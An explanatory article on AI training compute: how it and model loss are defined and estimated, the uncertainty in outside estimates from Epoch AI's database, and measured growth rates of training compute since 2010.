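# Trends in AI training compute and the prediction of large training runs from small ones

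## What training compute and loss are

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and use the total to compare models that differ in design, purpose and date. Loss measures a language model's error in predicting text, so a lower loss means better prediction. Forecasts of large training runs usually start from these two quantities because a developer can plan a run's compute in advance and try to predict the loss from it.

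Developers need forecasts because large training runs are expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. No developer repeats a run of that kind to find out whether a different mixture of data would have worked better, so developers have to choose the architecture, data and training procedure beforehand, using evidence from less expensive sources. MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes the usual approach, which is to train smaller, less costly models of the same family and estimate from them how the large one would perform.

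Small training runs are cheap individually, but their total cost can be large. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development compute spending that went to the runs that directly produced released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI, and 22.6% and 12.3% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The estimates have wide error bars. The final runs' share of the arithmetic performed was probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

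An outside forecaster, for instance in a government or an investment firm, wants to know how large the next runs will be and what they will yield, but sees none of the experiments. Past practice gives some guidance. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has raised training compute about 100 times with each whole-number generation of its GPT models, although GPT-5 broke the pattern. Budgets also help, but they don't show how much of the money will go to any single run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

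### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines tokens as words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. For example, one German title in the textbook has 12 words but 27 tokens. Developers state the size of a training dataset in tokens.

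A model's size is its number of parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training means finding good values for all of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin say current models range from under a billion to many trillions of parameters.

To process a token, the network multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the products. The compute per token therefore grows with the number of parameters, and the compute for a whole run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. Some measuring software counts the pair as one, so two figures for the same run can differ by a factor of two.

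FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures how fast it is done. The two are easy to confuse because chip makers advertise speeds and many papers write both as "FLOPS". The Nvidia H800, the chip that Denain and Wu assume in their cost calculations, has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At that speed, one H800 would take about 320 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's range for training OpenAI's GPT-4o. Older papers often use a unit that combines speed and time. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives compute in petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

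### Pretraining and post-training

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the network receives a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position it outputs a probability for each possible next token. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Because the text supplies the right answers, developers can use trillions of tokens without anyone labelling them.

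The resulting base model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers address this in post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. They first train the model on instructions with suitable responses (instruction tuning), and then on pairs of responses in which people or another model have marked the better one (preference alignment).

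Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a more recent addition. It uses tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. The model generates attempts at a problem, the program rewards the correct ones, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make rewarded attempts more probable. The model produces its own training material, token by token, instead of predicting a fixed text. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at a lower share of their peak speed during this stage because so much of the work is generation.

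The training compute of a released model is the total FLOP of the pretraining and post-training runs that produced it. It excludes earlier experiments and inference, the computation that serves users after training, so it is much smaller than the total compute behind the model. If the spending shares above are typical, the final runs cost between a tenth and a quarter of what the company spent on research compute in the same period.

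### Loss and perplexity

Suppose that a test text consists of two tokens, and that a model gives the first one a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.25. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. With natural logarithms, −ln 0.5 is 0.693 and −ln 0.25 is 1.386, so the loss is 1.04. For a text of n tokens the formula is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>),

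where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. Only the probability of the true token enters. How the model spread the remaining probability over wrong tokens makes no difference.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n makes texts of different lengths comparable. The logarithm also penalizes confident errors. A true token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Information theorists call −ln p the surprise of an event with probability p, so the loss, formally called cross-entropy, is the average surprise per token. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when the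 base is 2. In bits, the loss in the example is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5.

Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. In the example, e<sup>1.04</sup> is 2.83. Perplexity is also the n-th root of the inverse of the probability of the whole text, where n is the number of tokens. Here the text has two tokens and probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 1/8, so its perplexity is the square root of 8, which is again 2.83. This means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Since the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, some authors call it log-perplexity.

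Differences in loss are larger than they look. A reduction of 0.1 nats, say from 2.0 to 1.9, lowers perplexity by about 10% and raises the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens by about a tenth.

Losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same test text, and the models must not have trained on that text. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, should also be the same, as Jurafsky and Martin point out for perplexity. If another tokenizer cut the text in the two-token example into three tokens, and a model still gave the whole text a probability of 1/8, the loss would drop from 1.04 to 0.69 and the perplexity from 2.83 to 2, though the prediction would be no better. Developers who compare small and large models therefore keep the tokenizer and the test text fixed.

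Loss doesn't directly measure whether a model can solve a given task. Models with lower loss tend to produce better output, but loss is less closely related to performance on any particular test. In reinforcement learning, developers mostly track the reward or the share of problems solved.

### Growth rates and logarithmic axes

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The models Kaplan and colleagues trained ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, a span of a little over six orders of magnitude. On an ordinary axis, all but the largest few would overlap near zero. A logarithmic axis avoids this by giving equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000.

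Exponential growth means multiplication by the same factor in every period. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows fivefold each year goes 1, 5, 25, 125. On an ordinary axis, these values form a curve that seems to shoot up at the end, wherever the plot stops. Their base-10 logarithms, 0, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, rise by equal steps. In symbols, if C(t) = C<sub>0</sub> × g<sup>t</sup>, then log C(t) = log C<sub>0</sub> + t × log g, which is a straight line with slope log g. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the time axis is linear, and a bend in that line means the growth rate has changed.

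Growth rates can be given as a factor per year, as orders of magnitude per year, or as a doubling time. Growth by a factor of g per year is log<sub>10</sub> g orders of magnitude per year, with a doubling time of 12 × log 2 / log g months. For example, growth of five times a year, which is near the measured trend for training compute, is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

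| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.30 | 12 months | 6.6 years |
| 4 times | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 3.3 years |
| 5 times | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 2.0 years |

Growth of "five times a year" means that each year's value is five times the previous one, an increase of 400%. Small differences in the rate compound quickly. After five years, growth of four times a year multiplies the starting value by 1,024 and growth of five times a year by 3,125, although the two lines look close together on a logarithmic chart.

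### Power laws

Loss falls with training compute as a power law, meaning that loss is proportional to compute raised to a fixed exponent: L = a × C<sup>−b</sup>, where L is loss and C is compute. Multiplying C by ten therefore always multiplies L by 10<sup>−b</sup>. If b is 0.05, which is about what Kaplan and colleagues fitted for compute, and the loss is 3.00 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, then it would be 2.67 at 10<sup>21</sup>, 2.38 at 10<sup>22</sup> and 2.12 at 10<sup>23</sup>. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by a little less. Halving the loss would take 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute.

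Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b × log C. This is again a straight line, but now both axes have to be logarithmic, and the slope is −b. A developer can plot a few small models on such a chart, draw a straight line through the points and read off the predicted loss of a much larger model.

Extending a straight line predicts the loss only as long as the points follow that line, and a pure power law cannot hold forever. Text is partly unpredictable even to an ideal reader, so the loss must level off above zero. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts that Kaplan's group fitted the pure form and that later groups fitted the data better by adding a constant E for this irreducible loss, L = E + a × C<sup>−b</sup>. On a chart of the total loss, this line gradually flattens. It is straight only after E is subtracted from every measured loss, and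 E is itself an estimate. If E is 1.5, for example, a loss of 3.00 consists of 1.5 that compute can reduce and 1.5 that it cannot.

There is also no agreed explanation of why the loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out. Researchers have observed the pattern only over the range of models they have trained, so extending the line beyond that range assumes that the pattern continues.

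### Growth of compute and returns to compute

How training compute grows over time and what a given amount of it achieves are separate questions that need different evidence. Growth depends on budgets, chips, electricity and companies' decisions, and the evidence is the historical record of released models. What a given amount of compute achieves depends on the recipe, which is everything a developer fixes before a run except its scale. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which the developer varies the scale and keeps the recipe the same.

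A forecaster needs to know both how fast compute will grow and how loss falls as compute grows. If compute grew fivefold each year and loss followed the pure power law with b = 0.05, the loss of the largest models would be multiplied by 5<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.92, each year, provided that nobody improved the recipe. An error in either the growth rate or b would make the forecast wrong, and a good record of estimating one is no reason to trust an estimate of the other. A developer's budget already fixes roughly how large the run will be, so the developer can concentrate on predicting the loss that run would reach under each available recipe.

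## How training compute is estimated and which models are counted

Some developers publish the training compute of their models, but for most models outsiders have to estimate it. *Estimation*, part of the guide to Epoch AI's public database of AI models, describes two main methods. Operation counting calculates the total from the size of the network and the amount of training data, while the hardware method calculates it from the chips used and how long they ran. Epoch AI prefers operation counting when enough details are available, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about what fraction of the chips' maximum speed the developer achieved.

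### Operation counting

For a language model, the count comes to about six FLOP per parameter per training token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. Repeats count, so a text that the network reads three times enters D three times.

The factor of 6 is the sum of 2 FLOP per parameter for each token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the network passes its input through all its layers to predict a token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass then works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. At every layer, it computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each of these calculations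 takes about as much compute as the forward pass, as Epoch AI explains. Adjusting the parameters happens only once per large batch of tokens and adds very little compute.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

The rule is an approximation that works better for some networks than for others. The original Transformer, a Google translation model from 2017 whose design most language models still follow, has 213 million parameters and processed about 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, but Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count of the operations gives 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Most of the difference comes from 62 million parameters in tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers. The network looks these parameters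 up instead of multiplying by them. The formula gives too low a figure for convolutional networks, used mainly for images, because it counts each parameter once, while these networks apply the same parameters at many places in an image. For such networks, Epoch AI counts connections between units instead of parameters.

### The hardware method

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization.

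Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a developer achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30 to 50%.

Its worked example is iGPT-L, one version of ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, meaning that the number of Nvidia V100 chips times the number of days was about 2,500. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilization of 30%, the estimate is

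2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

OpenAI stated neither the utilization nor the number format, so Epoch AI had to assume both. The format matters because chips process numbers stored in fewer bits much faster. For MedBERT, a medical language model that took one V100 a week to train, the missing details about number format and chip settings could change the result by a factor of four. Utilization varies less, with Epoch AI citing reports of 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. But developers seldom publish it, and Epoch AI's *Records* lists a value for only 63 of 3,731 models.

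Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2 70B for both calculations. Its 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s come to 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at 40% utilization, while 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens come to 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The two results differ by 9%, so the arithmetic contributes little error when disclosure is good. The large uncertainties come from missing inputs.

### Estimates from benchmark scores and hints

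Many leading developers publish too little information for either method. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of some of their language models from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model being estimated. The final estimate is the median over all available benchmarks.

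To test this procedure, Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the other models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, compared with a known value of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, compared with a known value of 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

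The procedure estimates how much compute the reference models would have needed to reach the same scores. Developers with better training methods need less, so estimates for newer models tend to be too high. For this reason, Epoch AI didn't apply the procedure to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before answering, because this extra computation changes the relationship between training compute and scores. Most leading models now reason this way, so the procedure can be used on few new ones. Anyone studying how scores depend on compute also has to leave these estimates out, since they already assume such a relationship.

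Other estimates start from remarks by the companies. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred a range of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Inflection AI said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute for Inflection-2.5. An estimate for Inflection-2.5 therefore depends on the one for GPT-4, which Epoch AI based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

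Such estimates can change a lot. *Compute-intensive models*, an online table, listed xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, based partly on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. The list behind Epoch AI's growth estimate gives 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. For GPT-4.5, the same list gives 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, over three times the 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> in Epoch AI's list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The hardware method gives a range that includes only the higher figure. If OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at 30 to 50% of a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, the run took between 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

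### Mixture-of-experts models, shared bases and reinforcement learning

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain blocks of parameters called experts, and the network sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N in the formula has to be the number of parameters active for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, but only 22 billion are active for any one token. Epoch AI gives its training compute as 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Counting all the parameters would have given 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which actually took about eight times as much compute as Qwen3.

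Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, often on a much smaller dataset. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the new model's total and records the fine-tuning compute separately. The total therefore measures all the training that went into a model, but adding up the totals of several models can count the same run repeatedly. Epoch AI lists Google's PaLM, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM at 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each, although a single pretraining run accounts for nearly all of the compute in all three. Nvidia's three NVLM models have the same figure as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which they build on. A regression that treats such related models as independent observations will understate its statistical error. In its list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, however, Epoch AI doesn't count variants of the same base model separately.

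Distillation raises a similar problem. When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the small model benefits from the larger model's training compute, but most ways of counting leave that compute out of the small model's total. A low figure may therefore reflect efficient training or distillation from a model that took a lot of compute to train, and outsiders often can't tell which. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training it.

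In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts and then learns from them. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If the developer trains once on every generated token, the total is 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. If the developer discards three out of four attempts, the model generates four tokens for each one used in training, and the total rises to 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 FLOP per active parameter per training token. An estimate therefore requires both the number of tokens generated and the number used for training. The hardware method needs neither count, provided that the reported chip time covers both generation and training.

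Leaving out post-training compute would have mattered little for early reasoning models. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, at 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the additional training made up about 15% of R1's total. The share has probably grown since. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the lower total partly to OpenAI's decision to expand post-training, which gave better returns at the time. As post-training's share grows, outside estimates based only on parameters and pretraining tokens will miss more of the total.

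### Confidence labels and the effect of errors

Epoch AI labels each record by how far the true value could plausibly lie from the estimate. Each label represents a 90% interval for the most uncertain of training compute, parameter count and dataset size.

| Label | Factor either way | Typical evidence | Factor for the ratio of two such models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | Reported figures, or an estimate that assumes only the utilization | 5 |
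| Likely | 10 | An important detail is missing, such as the number format | 26 |
| Speculative | 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 130 |

The last column follows from the labels if the errors for the two models are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. The width of the ratio's interval, in orders of magnitude, is then the square root of the sum of the squares of the two models' widths. If each model's compute is uncertain by one order of magnitude, their ratio is uncertain by √2, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 26.

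Comparing two models' estimates is therefore weak evidence of which used more compute, unless the difference is very large. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-5 and 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok 4, and labels both estimates Speculative. Grok 4's figure is 7.6 times as large, but if the labels are taken literally, there is still about a one in four chance that GPT-5 used more.

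Long trends are much more robust. The models in Epoch AI's regression span more than 12 orders of magnitude, so random errors of one order or so mostly scatter the points around the line without tilting it. An error common to all records would shift the whole line without changing the growth rate. The growth rate is wrong only if the typical error changes over time. If the estimates were right at the start of a period and three times too high at the end, with the error growing steadily, the annual growth factor would be inflated by 3<sup>1/15</sup>, or 8%, over a 15-year period and by 3<sup>1/2</sup>, or 73%, over a two-year period. In the two-year case, true growth of five times a year would look like growth of nearly nine times. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased. If this is somewhat wrong, the 15-year trend changes little, but claims that growth has recently sped up or slowed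 down depend heavily on the assumption.

### Notable models and the filtered sample

In November 2026 the database contained 3,731 models. According to Epoch AI, 1,429 of them (38%) had a figure for training compute, and 1,128 (30%) were notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* calls a model notable if it meets any of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher;
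- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognized benchmark;
- comparable historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

The criteria have changed. The older *Epoch Database Guide* required only 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion, so trends published in different years use slightly different samples. Epoch AI also uses narrower groups. Its *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when released, although the description of the corresponding field in *Records* uses the top five. Large-scale models are those trained with at least 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, whatever their date.

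For its regression on notable models, Epoch AI began with a database of over 2,700 models. It kept the notable ones from 2010 onwards and dropped those without a publication date or a compute figure. This left 428, or about one in six. They include language models and systems for games, speech, images and protein structures. The newest is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025.

A trend in this sample describes prominent models, which are larger than typical ones. The cost criterion selects directly for compute, and its threshold rises as the most expensive models get more expensive. When a model family comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to record the version that used the most compute. The citation criterion probably makes the measured growth somewhat too steep. A paper usually needs years to collect 5,000 citations, so a small but influential model from 2012 has had time to qualify,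 but a similar one from 2025 has not. Recent models have to enter through cost, users or benchmark results, all of which favour large runs.

Secrecy has the opposite effect if the missing models are mostly large ones. *Tracking large-scale AI models*, an early count by Rahman, Owen and You, found 81 models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and another 86 that might have qualified but lacked confirmed training details. Epoch AI later identified 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. Eight of the 33, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure, only a judgement that they must be over the threshold. A regression on training compute has to drop such models. We can't tell from the database whether the selection criteria or the missing figures distort the growth rate more, because the answer depends on the figures that companies withhold.

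Companies withhold parameter counts, token counts and chip-hours partly for competitive reasons. When OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the numbers would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Competitors would learn more from the withheld figures than from the loss.

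### Closed models of 2026 and the largest known run

Less information about training compute is public for 2026. In August, an Epoch AI table of benchmark results listed no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.3. Claude Fable 5 is still labelled "Confident" because labels apply only to the fields Epoch AI has filled in. The available 2026 figures are for models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP). Extending the trend with only these models would make training compute appear to have fallen sharply since Grok 4.

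In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Its successor, Grok 5, had not come out by early December, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The Grok 4 figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, based on details about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. To perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time, the chips would have needed to run at about 56% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is above the usual range, or 28% of their peak 8-bit speed, which is slightly below it.

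Larger runs have probably taken place since. *My picture of the present in AI*, published on the forum LessWrong, applies the hardware method to Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. It assumes about 200,000 H100s, or an equivalent number of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, running for three months with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization. The result is 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than twice the figure for Grok 4. The inputs are guesses from each company's total computing capacity, so the estimate is at best Speculative by Epoch AI's standards. But it requires no unusual assumptions, and it is a reason to read "largest known run" as the largest one outsiders have enough information to estimate.

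## How fast training compute has grown

Researchers measure the growth of training compute by plotting each model's compute on a logarithmic axis against its publication date and fitting a straight line. In its latest analysis, Epoch AI fitted 428 notable models published between 2010 and September 2025 and found that compute grew by a factor of 4.7 a year, doubling every 5.4 months. The headline of the same analysis gives a factor of 4.4. The two rates differ by a factor of 2.7 when compounded over 15 years but by only 14% over two, so the discrepancy matters little for a short forecast. The choice of models and dates has a much larger effect on the estimated growth rate.

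### The fitted line

The line has the equation

log<sub>10</sub> C = a + b × t,

where C is training compute and t is the publication date in years. The fitting procedure chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. For the 428 models, the slope b is 0.67 orders of magnitude per year.

Epoch AI reports an R² of 0.60 and a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2 times a year. R² is the share of the variance in log compute that the line accounts for. It would be 1 if every model lay on the line and 0 if the date were no help in predicting compute. The width of the interval follows from R² and the number of models n, because the standard error of the slope is

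b × √((1 − R²) / (R² × (n − 2))).

The standard error is 0.027 orders of magnitude per year. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, a factor of 1.11 either way, which reproduces Epoch AI's range. The interval is narrow mainly because the sample is large. It covers only chance variation, assuming the models are independent draws scattered around one straight line. It leaves out any error from biased estimates, a skewed selection of models or a change in the true growth rate.

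Date leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, so models published at nearly the same time can differ widely in compute. In July 2019 Facebook published RoBERTa Large, a language model trained with 8.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and ten days later Pluribus, a poker program trained with 6.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. RoBERTa Large used about 130,000 times as much compute, a gap equal to seven and a half years of growth at the average rate. When Epoch AI tested an earlier version of the line in 2024 on models left out of the fit, the mean squared error was 3.27 in base-10 logarithms. That is a typical miss of 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60. The line therefore summarizes the average trend well but predicts the compute of any particular notable model very poorly. Field, budget and purpose account for much of the remaining variation.

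### OpenAI's estimate of 2018

An early measurement gave a much higher rate. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This is growth of about 11 times a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10. OpenAI based the estimate on only about 15 models, choosing well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published information to calculate how much. It aimed to estimate the compute for each model to within a factor of two or three.

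With so few points, the models at either end strongly affect the slope. OpenAI's series began with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier from the University of Toronto, and ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017. OpenAI estimated that training compute grew 300,000 times between them, which implies about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, over 200 times less. Most of the program's compute went into simulated games, so the total depends heavily on what one counts. With Epoch AI's figure, compute grew 4.2 times a year between the two models instead of 12.

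Other endpoints still suggest that the largest runs grew unusually fast in those years. Epoch AI's current figures show training compute growing about 11-fold a year from AlexNet to GNMT, a Google translation system of September 2016. But the GNMT figure is uncertain too. OpenAI's estimate, which is almost identical to Epoch AI's, was scaled up about 32-fold because the production system used far more data than the version whose compute OpenAI could calculate.

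Training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. If it had, starting from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have reached about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, nearly 4,000 times less. By 2021 another analyst, Lyzhov, was arguing that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Both OpenAI's conclusion and Lyzhov's depended on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. A very high estimate makes growth before 2017 look faster and growth after it look slower.

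### The claim of three eras

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected a much larger sample of 121 models going back to 1952. They fitted separate lines to three groups:

| Models | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5 times |
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3 times |
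| Large-scale, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3 times |

The intervals come from refitting each line to 1,000 random resamples of the models, with every compute estimate multiplied by a random factor between one half and two. They therefore account for some error in the compute estimates, unlike Epoch AI's current interval.

The dataset also shows why OpenAI's rate was so high. For the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program of December 2017, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result even though they had twice as many models. For the following four years they found 4.5 months. A single line fitted through both periods gives 5.7 months, longer than in either period, because the second line starts at about a twentieth of the compute at which the first one ends. A few very large systems had pulled up the end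 of the first line, and the typical model of 2018 used far less compute than they did.

A close fit did not mean that a trend would continue. Training compute for the seven large-scale models up to AlphaZero doubled every 3.0 months, with an R² of 0.95, but for the next 15 it doubled every 8.7 months. R² also depends on the length of the period. For all models, it was 0.70 between 2010 and 2022 but 0.33 between 2016 and 2022, although the estimated doubling times were similar, at 5.6 and 6.7 months. Compute grows less over a shorter period, so the same scatter around the trend accounts for more of the variance.

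The change around 2010 is the best supported of the proposed boundaries between eras. The intervals for the doubling time before and after it are far apart, and starting the later period in 2012 instead of 2010 changes its doubling time by only 0.1 months. In an addendum, OpenAI also found a doubling time of about two years between 1959 and 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The data before 2010 include only 19 models over six decades, and OpenAI expected its older estimates to be right only to an order of magnitude. But such errors are too small to explain the difference in growth rates. Over 12 years, the earlier rate would multiply compute by about 110 and the later one by about 40 million. The exact date of the change is less certain because the data show a bend rather than a sudden jump.

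The evidence for a separate trend among large-scale models is much weaker. Sevilla and colleagues first picked these models by eye, then set a threshold that reproduced their choice, 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models published around the same time. Lower thresholds, down to 0.54, gave doubling times of up to 11.6 months, so the slope does not depend much on the cutoff. But this doesn't establish that the two groups are distinct, because splitting a single group of models by compute would also produce an upper and a lower group, each with its own trend line. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction. When they looked only at models that set a new compute record, leaving out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the doubling time was 7.2 months before 2016 and 7.5 months after.

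### A slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI revisited the question in its 2024 report with three times as many compute estimates. It compared a simple exponential with three alternatives: one whose growth rate changes at some date, one that also allows a jump in level, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. It used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that is lower (better) when a model fits the data closely and higher when it has more parameters.

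For notable models, the simple exponential scored best, at 1,352, against 1,355 to 1,361 for the other curves. Epoch AI still could not rule out a recent acceleration. When it allowed the growth rate to change and refitted the curve to random resamples of the data, the 90% interval for the latest growth rate ran from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year. In some resamples, the best date for the change was as late as October 2023, so Epoch AI had only a handful of models from a few months to estimate the new rate.

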